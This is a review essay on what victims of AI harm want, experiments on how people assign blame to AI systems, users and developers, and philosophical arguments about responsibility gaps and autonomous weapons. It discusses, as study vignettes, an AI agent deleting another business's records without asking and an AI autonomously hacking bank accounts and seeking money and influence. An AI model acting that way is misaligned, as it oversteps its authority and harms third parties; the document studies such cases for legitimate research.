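Little research has examined what happens to people after an AI system harms them. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the responses to real incidents, notes that researchers have paid much more attention to identifying harms than to repairing them. Most evidence about what victims want comes from victims of crime, who differ from many victims of AI because a crime usually has a culprit.

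*Too readily dismissed?* (Pemberton, 2012) reviews survey evidence that crime victims as a group are no more punitive than other people. But these surveys mostly reach victims of offences such as burglary and common assault. Pemberton found evidence that people with high levels of post-traumatic stress, and the families of murder victims, do tend to be more punitive. This difference matters for AI because a driverless car can kill someone, while a coding agent more often disrupts someone's work for a week.

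Victims want many things besides punishment. Pemberton groups their needs into compensation and support, security, acknowledgement, and retribution. One response can meet several of these needs. For instance, a sincere apology acknowledges the victim and may also satisfy some of the desire for retribution, because making one is hard on the offender.

Pemberton finds no evidence that ever longer sentences help victims, or that executions bring families "closure". But sentences that seem far too lenient can hurt victims. He quotes the legal scholar J. K. Bilz, who calls punishment a "referendum on the social standing and worth of the victim". Acquittals can slow recovery from rape and domestic violence, partly because they may seem to deny that the victim suffered a crime.

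If this is right, victims of AI may find it painful to hear that nobody was to blame, because it can sound as if nothing important happened to them. An inquiry can avoid giving this impression by setting out exactly how the system failed and saying plainly that the victim should never have been put in danger, even if it concludes that the engineers took every reasonable precaution.

McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, reviewed 14 studies of crime victims and found mixed evidence that harsher punishment reduces the desire for revenge. Two of three studies found a link, but in one of them it disappeared after researchers accounted for post-traumatic stress. In the third, victims who were more satisfied with their compensation had weaker feelings of revenge years after the trial. One of the two studies that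 found a link also found that whether the offender had admitted wrongdoing made no difference to victims' desire for revenge.

The best evidence concerns restorative justice conferences, where victims meet the offender. In four randomised trials, victims who attended had less desire for violent revenge than victims who went through the ordinary process. McGaughey and colleagues suggest this is because offenders often apologise and promise to change, and can explain that they didn't single the victim out, which may relieve victims who blame themselves.

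A company could offer victims of its AI system much of this, including an account of what went wrong, compensation and changes to prevent a repeat. But a conference normally involves someone who did wrong. An apology from a blameless engineer would mean something different, so we can't assume it would have the same effect.

Public anger isn't a reliable guide to what victims want. In experiments at New York University, reported by PsyPost, uninvolved people made decisions about justice that conflicted with the victims' wishes. *Slachtofferschap en vergelding* (2025), a Dutch article on victims and retribution, likewise distinguishes the moral injury that victims suffer from the outrage of people who speak in their name. It defends retribution as a way to recognise victims, rather than as revenge.

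### The satisfaction gap

Punishing an AI system, or a person in its place, might not satisfy the victims and the public even if the law allows it. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call this possibility a *satisfaction gap*.

Punishing a stand-in may not satisfy people's desire for retribution, because they can't choose to feel better when someone other than the apparent culprit suffers. If a victim blames the machine, jailing its developer may seem irrelevant. Punishing the machine may not satisfy the victim either, because deleting software may not seem to harm it.

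Unlike a retribution gap, in which nobody deserves punishment, a satisfaction gap can occur even when the law punishes someone who deserves it. Conversely, people who thrash a robot might feel satisfied even though the robot didn't deserve punishment.

Ungless and colleagues proposed the satisfaction gap as a question for research. Eng and Yam have since tested part of it in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*. Their participants saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them, but felt that this did less to restore justice than punishing a human. The difference didn't appear consistently across the studies, and Eng and Yam didn't test whether punishing a stand-in would work better.

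Research on animals suggests that a stand-in can be a poor substitute for the offender. In *Judging the Goring Ox* (2014), participants thought that an animal that had attacked someone deserved to die more than a nearly identical animal that hadn't. Machines have a further disadvantage, because punishment is more satisfying when the punisher learns how it affected the wrongdoer, according to evidence cited in *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*. A deleted agent can't respond, and an apology it writes beforehand may not convince anyone that the punishment affected it.

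Ungless and colleagues think that punishing AI might still be worthwhile because it expresses condemnation. That may be true for some victims, but officials can use a formal finding to condemn what happened without pretending that the machine deserved punishment.

### Three claims about the desire

People who say that policy should respect the desire for retribution may mean quite different things:

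- **Evidence:** if people want someone punished, that is evidence that someone deserves it.
- **Harm:** leaving the desire unfulfilled hurts people, and policy should take this into account.
- **Prediction:** the desire will lead people to act in certain ways, and policy has to allow for what they do.

The claim about evidence is the weakest. Participants in *Judging the Goring Ox* were more inclined to think an animal deserved to die when its victim seemed a greater loss, although this made the animal no more culpable. Likewise, public fury after a driverless car kills a child is evidence of how terrible the death was, but not of whether an engineer was reckless. People's judgments are better evidence if they have studied the engineer's decisions, but then we can examine those decisions ourselves.

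The claim about harm is more plausible, because resentment can be painful even when it is inaccurate. But the right remedy depends on why people are suffering. If a family is angry because the company won't explain how its car killed their daughter, the company should explain. If they wrongly believe an engineer ignored a warning, an independent investigation might change their minds. Some families may know all the facts and still want someone to suffer. Their distress counts too, but it can't justify punishing an innocent person, any more than the distress of the family whose house burned down could justify jailing a neighbour.

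The claim about prediction can be true even if the desire for retribution is unreasonable. Police can keep rival football fans apart without deciding whose anger is justified. Similarly, a city that allows driverless cars should be ready for attacks on them after a fatal crash, and a company should expect angry jurors to want to award punitive damages.

However, people seem to act on the desire much less often than they feel it. McGaughey and colleagues cite a study in which 97 percent of participants had thought about revenge but only 19 percent had acted on those thoughts. In a study of students, 64 percent had wanted revenge and 1.6 percent had taken it through physical violence. Still, if 100,000 people were furious with the same company, even a far smaller percentage could do serious damage.

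If officials expect people to be angry, they have reason to protect the cars and their backup drivers, start an independent inquiry quickly and give victims a chance to speak. But expected anger is a poor reason to prosecute whoever was nearest, because giving angry crowds a scapegoat would teach them that threats work.

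## Whom people blame in experiments

Officials planning for public anger after an AI system does harm need to know whom people are likely to blame. Researchers usually study this by describing an invented incident, asking participants how much each party is to blame, and changing a detail to see whether the answers change. The answers can't settle who deserves blame, but they can show whether people assign it according to control, knowledge and care, which are what make blame fitting. People's judgments deserve less trust if they shift with details that make no difference to what anyone did.

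### Jurors who could blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in civil cases about AI. Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, under which someone is at fault if a careful person would have acted differently, doing so would probably have prevented the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four cases in which a victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that built and ran it. None of the parties had intended any harm.

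| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces excerpts for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and a scammer uses one of the recordings to trick her husband | 15.6% |
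| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI diet plan, adds a fast that his friend suggested, and ends up in hospital | 9.5% |

In the first phase, participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. In the second phase, the researchers told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

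The data loss case is much like the PocketOS deletion. The AI system finds that the server is full, assumes that the older records no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. One participant gave the system 65 percent of the fault because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed this. In the first answer, blame for the machine replaced blame for its maker, as Véliz feared.

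Some of the blame was clearly misplaced. In the weight-loss case, the AI's diet plan came with a warning to consult a doctor, and the victim's doctor testified that the plan was safe and had not damaged the victim's kidneys. Nearly a tenth of the answers still assigned some fault to the AI system.

People did better at comparing the victim, the user and the company. For most of these parties, participants had said whether the party contributed to the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Sometimes a participant's answers gave more reasons to blame one party than another, for example if the user and the company both could have prevented the harm but only the user should have. In 84 percent of such comparisons, the participant assigned the party with more reasons for blame at least as much of the fault as the other. But when a participant gave identical answers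 about two parties, the shares of fault they assigned to the two were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time.

Participants were fairly consistent about who was more at fault, but much less consistent about how much more. They had answered the questions about duty and opportunity just before dividing the fault, which may have made them more consistent than real jurors would be. Claims that an AI accident leaves a shortfall in blame depend on judging amounts of blame, so the inconsistency about amounts is still a reason for caution about those claims.

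### Where the machine's share went

Three participants gave the same first answer in the leaked manuscript case, but they moved the AI's 15 percent in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant 167's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| Participant 99's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| Participant 33's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

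Participant 167 assigned the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The other two shifted blame to the author who had lost his book deal and the editor who had uploaded the novel. Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. It resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the person blamed can be the victim.

Participant 99 may not have changed their mind about anybody. Without the AI system, the original shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. Rounded, these are the numbers participant 99 entered. The victim and the user gained 8 points between them, but the proportions of fault among the three stayed the same.

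Participant 33 instead put the victim's share about 13 points above the rescaled figure, the user's about 4 points above, and the company's 17 points below. The company's share fell from 40 to 30. If a court subtracted the victim's share from the $100,000, this change would cost the victim $15,000.

Participants had given the AI system some fault in 97 answers that passed the checks. Measured against the standard that the company should absorb all of it, blame leaked in 71 of these answers, or 73 percent. It went only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. After proportional rescaling, leakage remained in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (Rescaling is impossible for the other two answers, which had given the AI system all the fault.)

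The lower figure is better evidence that people's judgments changed. The 73 percent figure includes everyone who, like participant 99, merely filled up the total, and it depends on the idea that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. The researchers use that idea as a reference point without fully endorsing it.

Even the 27 percent may be too high. Some participants might have revised their answers with the AI system still on the list, and no group divided the fault a second time that way to test this. Participants could see their earlier answers, so they hadn't forgotten them.

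The percentages also had to add up to a fixed total, which blame need not do. When the researchers removed the AI system, the author's carelessness in emailing his novel did not change. A participant who thought the AI system deserved 15 percent might have wanted to say that nobody now deserved that part of the blame, but the three shares had to add up to 100. Jurors who divide fault by percentage face the same constraint, so the experiment is better evidence about what juries might do than about whom people think blameworthy.

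In a third phase, participants learned how their percentages would affect who paid. Few then shifted fault enough to change who would pay, but one participant raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, the lowest figure that could make it pay for the user's fault too. The participant explained this by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the case description. Some people may first decide who should pay and then adjust the facts to match.

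### Blame without much of a mind

Nguyen and colleagues found little evidence that people blame AI systems more when they see minds in them. They asked participants to what extent the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. The answers correlated only weakly with how much fault participants had assigned to the AI in the two cases (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feelings), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Two thirds of participants said that the systems they used felt no pain or pleasure.

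A larger survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), did find that the more mind people saw in an AI system, the more *moral agency*, or capacity to do right or wrong, they gave it. Its 975 participants in the United States rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, but they gave AI systems higher scores for moral agency. On a scale from 0 to 100, a Roomba vacuum scored 23 and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 55, close to a chimpanzee and far below a corporation or an adult human, who scored 94.

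The two results may differ because Ladak and colleagues asked about the mind and moral agency of the same system, whereas the mock jurors judged a fictional system and then described the minds of real ones.

But seeing a mind can't fully explain the survey's results either. Participants scored Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest for planning and self-control, but fairly low on moral agency. The Tesla may have scored higher because a car can kill someone. One of the two questions behind the moral agency score was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. People may answer this by thinking about how bad the harm would be, and even a dinner plate got a moral agency score of 9.

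These surveys also don't show what people mean when they say a machine is at fault. If they think it feels nothing and can barely plan, they may mean only that it worked badly. Or they may disapprove of what it did without resenting the machine, which Altehenger and colleagues think can be fitting. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants whether the machine owed anyone an apology, or whether they would also say a faulty lift was at fault.

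### An AI system that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, which avoided the problem of ratings having to add up to a fixed total. Each of their five studies recruited between 50 and 160 people from the UK and the US.

Participants read versions of a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. In the misuse version, Brown orders the hack. In one misalignment version, he asks the AI system only to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank. In the other, he merely mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI system starts seeking money and influence on its own. Later studies added a careless developer or split the AI system into a language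 model that plans and a tool that acts.

| Version of the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI system | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI system chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI system chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
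| User asks for money, developer had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI system described as two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not in the story |

Participants reasonably gave Brown most of the blame when he ordered a crime, and much less when he had asked for something innocent. Their judgments of causality followed the same pattern. When Brown ordered the hack, they rated him as more of a cause than the AI system (82 to 62), although the AI system was closer to the theft. When he asked only for money, they rated the AI system as more of a cause (80 to 51).

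Other answers are harder to defend. Participants gave Brown 49 points of blame when he had given no instruction and had only talked about his plans. Some may have suspected him of hinting, but nothing in the story suggests he was. Participants also blamed an AI system that sought power for itself no more than one that chose a terrible way to carry out a request.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When the AI system told Brown to generate money and he decided to hack the bank, participants gave him 94 points of blame and the AI system 26. An AI system had received 74 for the same decision. So participants blamed a machine less than a person for the same choice, as they should if a machine lacks some of what makes people blameworthy. But 74 points is still a lot, given that most philosophers think an AI system can't deserve any blame.

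Blame for the developer was about 80 points whether it had ignored worrying test results to get ahead of its competitors or had failed to run adequate tests. When the developer had failed to run adequate tests, blame for the user was 36 points instead of 50. Blame for the AI system was 68 instead of 74, a difference that could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer reduces blame for the user but not for the AI system.

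The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the two drops did not differ significantly in a direct test. The version with the developer also mentions that Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI system unsupervised. If anything, this detail should have increased the blame Brown received, so including the developer may have had a larger effect than it appears.

Blame for Brown fell from 50 to 28 under the two-part description, although he had made the same request with the same result. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assign each party less responsibility when there are more parties to consider, even if the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. But describing software in more detail can't make its user less blameworthy, so this drop is the clearest sign that the ratings don't track fitting blame.

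Carro and Lagnado also say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI system acted independently. But Matthias and Sparrow claim that nobody *deserves* blame in such cases, and they could accept that people blame somebody anyway. Danaher's argument even implies that they will. The developer in these stories was also careless. Testing people's reactions to a gap would require a story in which the developer had run every reasonable test and warned its users, and none of the five studies includes such a story.

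### Paying to punish people who took an AI's advice

Participants can give someone 80 points of blame without consequences for themselves or anyone else. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money instead. They first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 points while 40 went to a charity. Some had read advice recommending one of the options, written by another person or by GPT-4.

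A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what people had chosen, what they had been advised to choose and who had written the advice. The participants could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person they were judging. The researchers paid a randomly selected tenth of the participants according to their decisions.

On average, participants spent 5.4 points to punish people who had chosen selfishly without any advice. They spent 4.3 points when the advice had recommended the selfish choice and 6.1 when it had recommended the generous one. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4. After selfish advice, the averages were 4.35 for human advice and 4.33 for AI advice, and the sample was large enough that a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

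Blaming the AI therefore worked as a partial excuse, reducing the punishment by about a fifth, as much as blaming a human adviser did. Quality of will can explain the extra punishment for ignoring generous advice, because someone who refuses to give right after reading a case for giving seems more firmly set against it.

When Leib and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility between the person and the adviser, they held people who had followed selfish advice slightly more responsible if the advice came from an AI, by about two points on a 100-point scale. This difference had no visible effect on what participants spent. Perhaps it was too small to be worth paying for, or perhaps being asked to divide responsibility made participants think more about the adviser.

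Spending on punishment isn't a pure measure of blame either. About a quarter of participants never punished anyone, and participants spent an average of 2 points to punish people who had made the generous choice. Also, the AI in this experiment only gave advice, and participants couldn't punish it. The results concern people who do wrong with a machine's encouragement, so we can learn little from them about cases like PocketOS, where no person chose the harmful act.

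### The wish to punish machines, five years later

An older experiment found that people want to punish the machine itself. Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported it in 2021 in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war, then rated that agent on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

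| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Most participants who judged a machine doubted that punishment would deter it or satisfy the need for retribution, though they were more hopeful that it could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed giving machines property or physical independence, without which machines are hard to fine or imprison. Lima and colleagues concluded that people want to punish machines even though they believe punishment would achieve little and are unwilling to grant machines what would make it possible.

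According to their abstract, participants attributed no mental state to the machines, but the ratings suggest a little awareness. Participants also differed from one another. A significant number wanted no punishment for the machine, and those who wanted more of it tended to be more optimistic about deterrence and retribution. So the conflict, though real, is probably milder in many individuals than in the averages.

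Ungless and colleagues point out that participants saw punishment as only rehabilitative, much like the feedback developers use to train a model. This would make the wish to punish machines more sensible. But participants who thought machines could learn from their mistakes were no keener to punish them than those who didn't, so the hope of reforming a machine doesn't seem to explain why people want to punish it.

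Later work supports parts of this picture. Ladak and colleagues also found that people see little mind in AI systems but still hold them somewhat responsible. Eng and Yam found that punishing a machine seems to restore justice less than punishing a human. Lima and colleagues had wondered whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish its machine. The bank-hacking studies suggest the effect may be small, though they measured blame rather than punishment.

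Blaming machines appeared less common in the mock-juror study. Participants had a legal definition of fault and three other parties to choose from, and 64 percent assigned no fault to the AI system in either case. People may be more willing to condemn a machine when a researcher asks about it directly.

People do not consistently blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision, and others in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than human drivers. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study in which people blamed a car's automated system less than its human driver when both had made mistakes.

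### Bystanders judging stories

All these experiments except the one on advice relied on brief descriptions, and the wording may have influenced participants' answers. In the bank story, the AI system "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. This wording leads participants to think of the AI system as someone who makes choices. An engineer might have written instead that a badly specified request produced an unsafe output, and participants might then have blamed the developer more.

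Invented cases also include facts that are hard to establish in real ones. The mock jurors read that the company could easily have made its AI system ask before deleting files. People who hear about a real accident, such as the Uber crash, know much less at first, so the experiments can't show whom they blame in the first week.

None of the participants had lost anything, so in Strawson's terms they could feel indignation on a victim's behalf but not a victim's resentment. This matters less for predicting what juries will do, since jurors are bystanders too. But the author who lost his book deal might have divided the fault differently from the mock jurors, especially as many of them thought he was partly to blame.

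Most of the evidence consists of what people say. Only Leib and colleagues required people to pay if they wanted to punish, and they found that punishment didn't match what people said about responsibility. Nobody in these experiments could pay to punish an AI system, so people who say they want one punished may be choosing that answer only because a researcher offered it.

Almost all the participants lived in the United States, and the rest in the UK. The mock jurors had to have a university degree, which real jurors don't need. Leib and colleagues cite research in which people from different cultures disagreed widely about the moral choices self-driving cars should make, so people elsewhere may also blame machines differently.

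Researchers could avoid several of these problems by studying real incidents. For example, they could ask the rental businesses that lost their bookings on that Saturday in April whom they resented at the time, and whether their answer changed after Railway recovered the data.

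## Whether a lack of anyone to blame is a reason not to deploy

Most people in these experiments found someone to blame. If nobody actually deserved blame for the harm a machine caused, some philosophers would oppose using it for that reason alone. Others would allow it if it did less harm than people do, and a few think having nobody to blame can be an advantage.

### An answer for the relatives

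Sparrow holds that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for each death it causes, above all for the deaths of civilians. One of his reasons is that an army fails to respect the people it kills, and treats them "like vermin", if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them. Another is that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were. He also expects armies to behave much worse if courts can't identify anyone to prosecute for war crimes.

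He allows for exceptions, because accidents happen in every war. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody decides which passer-by will step on one. If he is right that none of the programmer, the officer and the machine can fairly be blamed, autonomous weapons have the same defect. Using them would then be unfair either to the people they may kill or to an officer who takes the blame anyway.

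Sparrow's condition requires only that someone be responsible, and a person can be responsible without being blameworthy. A soldier who lawfully kills an enemy soldier, for example, is responsible for the death but may deserve no blame. Likewise, a commander who deploys a well-tested autonomous weapon could tell a dead civilian's family who decided to use it, why, and what risk the army accepted. The commander couldn't explain why the weapon picked that person. But when an artillery shell lands off target, the family also learns only why the army fired, and Sparrow doesn't think artillery is forbidden.

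### Tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. In their view, it is negligent to give a weapon to anyone or anything not competent to use it, whether a child or a robot.

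They accept, however, that a machine can kill someone without anyone being to blame. Their explanation starts with a bridge and goes roughly as follows:

1. Society decides how reliable the bridge has to be, which they call its *tolerance level*. The decision weighs the cost of building it, its value, the expected cost of failure and who would bear that cost. For example, the bridge might have to last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons.
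2. The engineer has to build to that standard, an official has to inspect the work, and drivers have to obey the weight limit.
3. If the bridge collapses, investigators check whether anyone failed to do their part. A driver who took a 7-ton truck across is to blame. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too.
4. If everyone did their part, the standard itself may have been too low. The public may then be responsible, since the engineer may have had no reason to doubt the rules.
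5. If the standard was high enough, nobody is to blame. A flood of a kind expected once in 300 years might destroy the bridge, and the money for a stronger one might have done more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller say that the last kind of failure falls "outside" the tolerance level, because it goes beyond the reliability that morality required.

With some products, a single failure can't show whether anyone did anything wrong. Suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients should hallucinate after taking the malaria drug mefloquine. One case is very weak evidence that the drug exceeds that rate. Among 10,000 patients, about ten cases would be acceptable and fifty would suggest that something is wrong. The manufacturer may owe the ten patients compensation, because it knew the drug could harm people, but it isn't to blame if selling the drug was justified.

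A robot weapon would be more like the drug than the bridge. For instance, the standard might allow it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller use Judith Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right (acting against it) and *violating* it (acting against it wrongly). An army that met a justified standard would infringe the civilian's right not to be killed without violating it.

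### Moving risk onto other people

Someone might object that for weapons the only acceptable standard is perfection. An army that sends robots protects its own soldiers and exposes the other side's civilians to a new danger that they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing ways to reduce a risk. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between four policies, which they label E to H:

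| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were, for the benefit of everyone else. Those people could reasonably object. G benefits people unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G but may not be available.

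Robot weapons could resemble G, because the soldiers they replace would face no risk and civilians would face less than they do now. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and as little as technology allows. Ronald Arkin expects robots to be safer for civilians, while Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Simpson and Müller think some robots will meet both conditions, especially where there are few civilians, as in air combat and underwater, and they favour regulating robot weapons over banning them.

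The comparison assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government starts a war only because using robots keeps its own soldiers out of danger, the civilians would otherwise have had peace, and the robots have made them much less safe. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and don't try to answer it.

### Can a gap exist and not matter?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is willing to accept that gaps exist, but doubts that they are much of a problem. He rejects the fear that they would encourage carelessness because, as other critics also point out, an unpredictable machine doesn't excuse anyone's carelessness or malice. We can still justly blame careless people, punish them and make them pay compensation.

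Königs also denies that the usual rules of war require anyone to be responsible. Armies must attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to what they gain, and use the least harmful means available. Whether an army obeys these rules doesn't depend on whether anyone is responsible for its weapons. Sparrow therefore needs a further rule that someone must be responsible. Königs thinks respect is too weak a basis for that rule, because an army that had to choose between a sign of respect and saving one life should save the life. It could show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute of silence.

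A widow wouldn't learn from a monument why her husband died, so these examples don't answer Sparrow's point about relatives. She might learn it from a public investigation, even if the investigation found no one to blame.

*"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, by Champagne, argues that Königs can't consistently say that responsibility gaps exist but don't matter. Calling something a calamity implies that it is bad, so it makes no sense to say that a calamity happened but doesn't matter, and Champagne thinks the same is true of a responsibility gap. Königs had anticipated this objection and wrote that, on such a definition, he would deny that gaps exist. Champagne would welcome that as progress. But when a machine causes a death for which no one is to blame, we still have to decide whether to use the machine, regardless of whether we call the case a harmless gap or no gap at all.

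Champagne also argues, more practically, that losing the ability to assign responsibility must be bad because responsibility deters people from causing harm. A malfunction is normally our evidence that a manufacturer was careless, but if a machine makes its own decisions, a bad result may be only weak evidence about its maker. Königs can reply that careless makers are still blameworthy, but that won't deter them if nobody can tell them apart from careful ones.

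This seems to be the best reason to worry about gaps, but it supports demanding evidence more than it supports a ban. Regulators could require makers to keep their test results and records of what their machines did. If a maker can't show how often its machine fails, that is a good reason to keep the machine out of use, whoever would be to blame for the failures.

Champagne compares autonomous machines to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* that fires tiny cowboys who choose their own direction. He doubts that we would give such guns to the police, or that we could fairly hold an officer responsible for where the bullets went. But a police chief who issued the guns, knowing what they were like, would be an obvious person to blame. If the cowboys hit bystanders less often than ordinary bullets do, it would also be harder to say why the police shouldn't use the guns.

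### Forty lives

Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year. In 40 cases a driver is drunk, speeding or otherwise to blame, and the other 60 are nobody's fault. A fleet of automated cars would cause 60 deaths a year, and nobody would be to blame for any of them because its makers and operators have taken every reasonable precaution.

The city would have 60 deaths instead of 100, and the number of families with nobody to blame would be 60 either way. The share of deaths without a culprit would rise from 60 to 100 percent, which sounds like a serious responsibility gap, but the increase would come entirely from having 40 fewer deaths with a culprit.

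Let *c* be the harm to a family of having nobody to blame, measured against a death, so that if *c* is 0.1, ten such families count as much as one death. The total harm is then 100 + 60*c* with human drivers and 60 + 60*c* with the fleet, so the fleet is better by the equivalent of 40 deaths, however much the relatives' loss matters.

One could instead count having someone to blame as a benefit to the family, worth *b*. The totals are then 100 − 40*b* for human drivers and 60 for autonomous cars, so human drivers do better only if *b* is greater than 1, which would mean that families prefer having someone to blame to having their relative back.

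The result is less clear if the fleet is only slightly safer. If it caused 90 deaths, it would save 10 lives but leave 30 more families with nobody to blame, and it would be worse overall if *c* were more than a third. If it caused 98 deaths, it would be worse if *c* were more than about 0.05. In such a close case, the relatives' having nobody to blame could reasonably count against the fleet. But the operator could still give victims other things they want, such as an explanation and compensation, so *c* should include only the loss that remains after that.

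These totals don't show who dies. Suppose that human drivers kill 10 cyclists and 90 other people, and the fleet would kill 20 cyclists and 40 others. The city would still save 40 lives, but cyclists would be in twice as much danger. They could make the same complaint as the unlucky million under policy F, even if someone were to blame for every crash.

### When every option is bad

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome in choices where two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she saves, she may feel for years that she failed the other.

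Danaher thinks the feeling lasts because conflicting obligations are more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs, a comparison he borrows from Bernard Williams. If you think you got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you stop believing it was a Friday. But if you want two holidays and can take only one, you may go on wanting the other.

People can cope with a tragic choice by telling themselves it wasn't tragic, by accepting the burden, or by passing the choice to someone else. Passing it on usually moves the distress to that person. For example, Facebook's users are spared disturbing posts because human moderators have to look at them. A machine presumably feels no distress, so giving it the choice could remove the burden altogether. This works only if we don't blame the person who gave it the choice.

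Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the result is open to criticism. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may be right to let an arbitrator decide, and the arbitrator's decision isn't theirs.

He recommends delegating only tragic choices, and only to reliable systems. He warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgment. Companies might also describe an ordinary decision as tragic to avoid responsibility. He would therefore make them openly justify delegating a decision beforehand, and suggests social insurance for unexpected harms.

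Even within these limits, the machine seems to relieve people of guilt and unfair criticism more than of blame they deserve. A doctor who chooses carefully between two patients isn't blameworthy. She feels something closer to the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver. So Danaher has found a benefit of delegation, but it doesn't follow that replacing a blameworthy driver with a blameless machine would be good.

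Danaher's proposal may also conflict with what Sparrow thinks relatives are owed. Danaher suggests that in tragic cases it can be better if a system doesn't reveal how it weighed competing considerations. That might spare the hospital's staff, but the family of the patient who died may want to know how the system weighed them.

### What would be lost without blame

Gogoshin (2024) argues in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that people worry about responsibility gaps because they assume our practices of blame and praise are worth protecting. In Gogoshin's view, these practices serve mainly to encourage responsible behavior, which prevents harm, and to get people to repair the harm they have done. Both help people trust one another and cooperate. But blame often serves these purposes badly, and other methods may serve them better.

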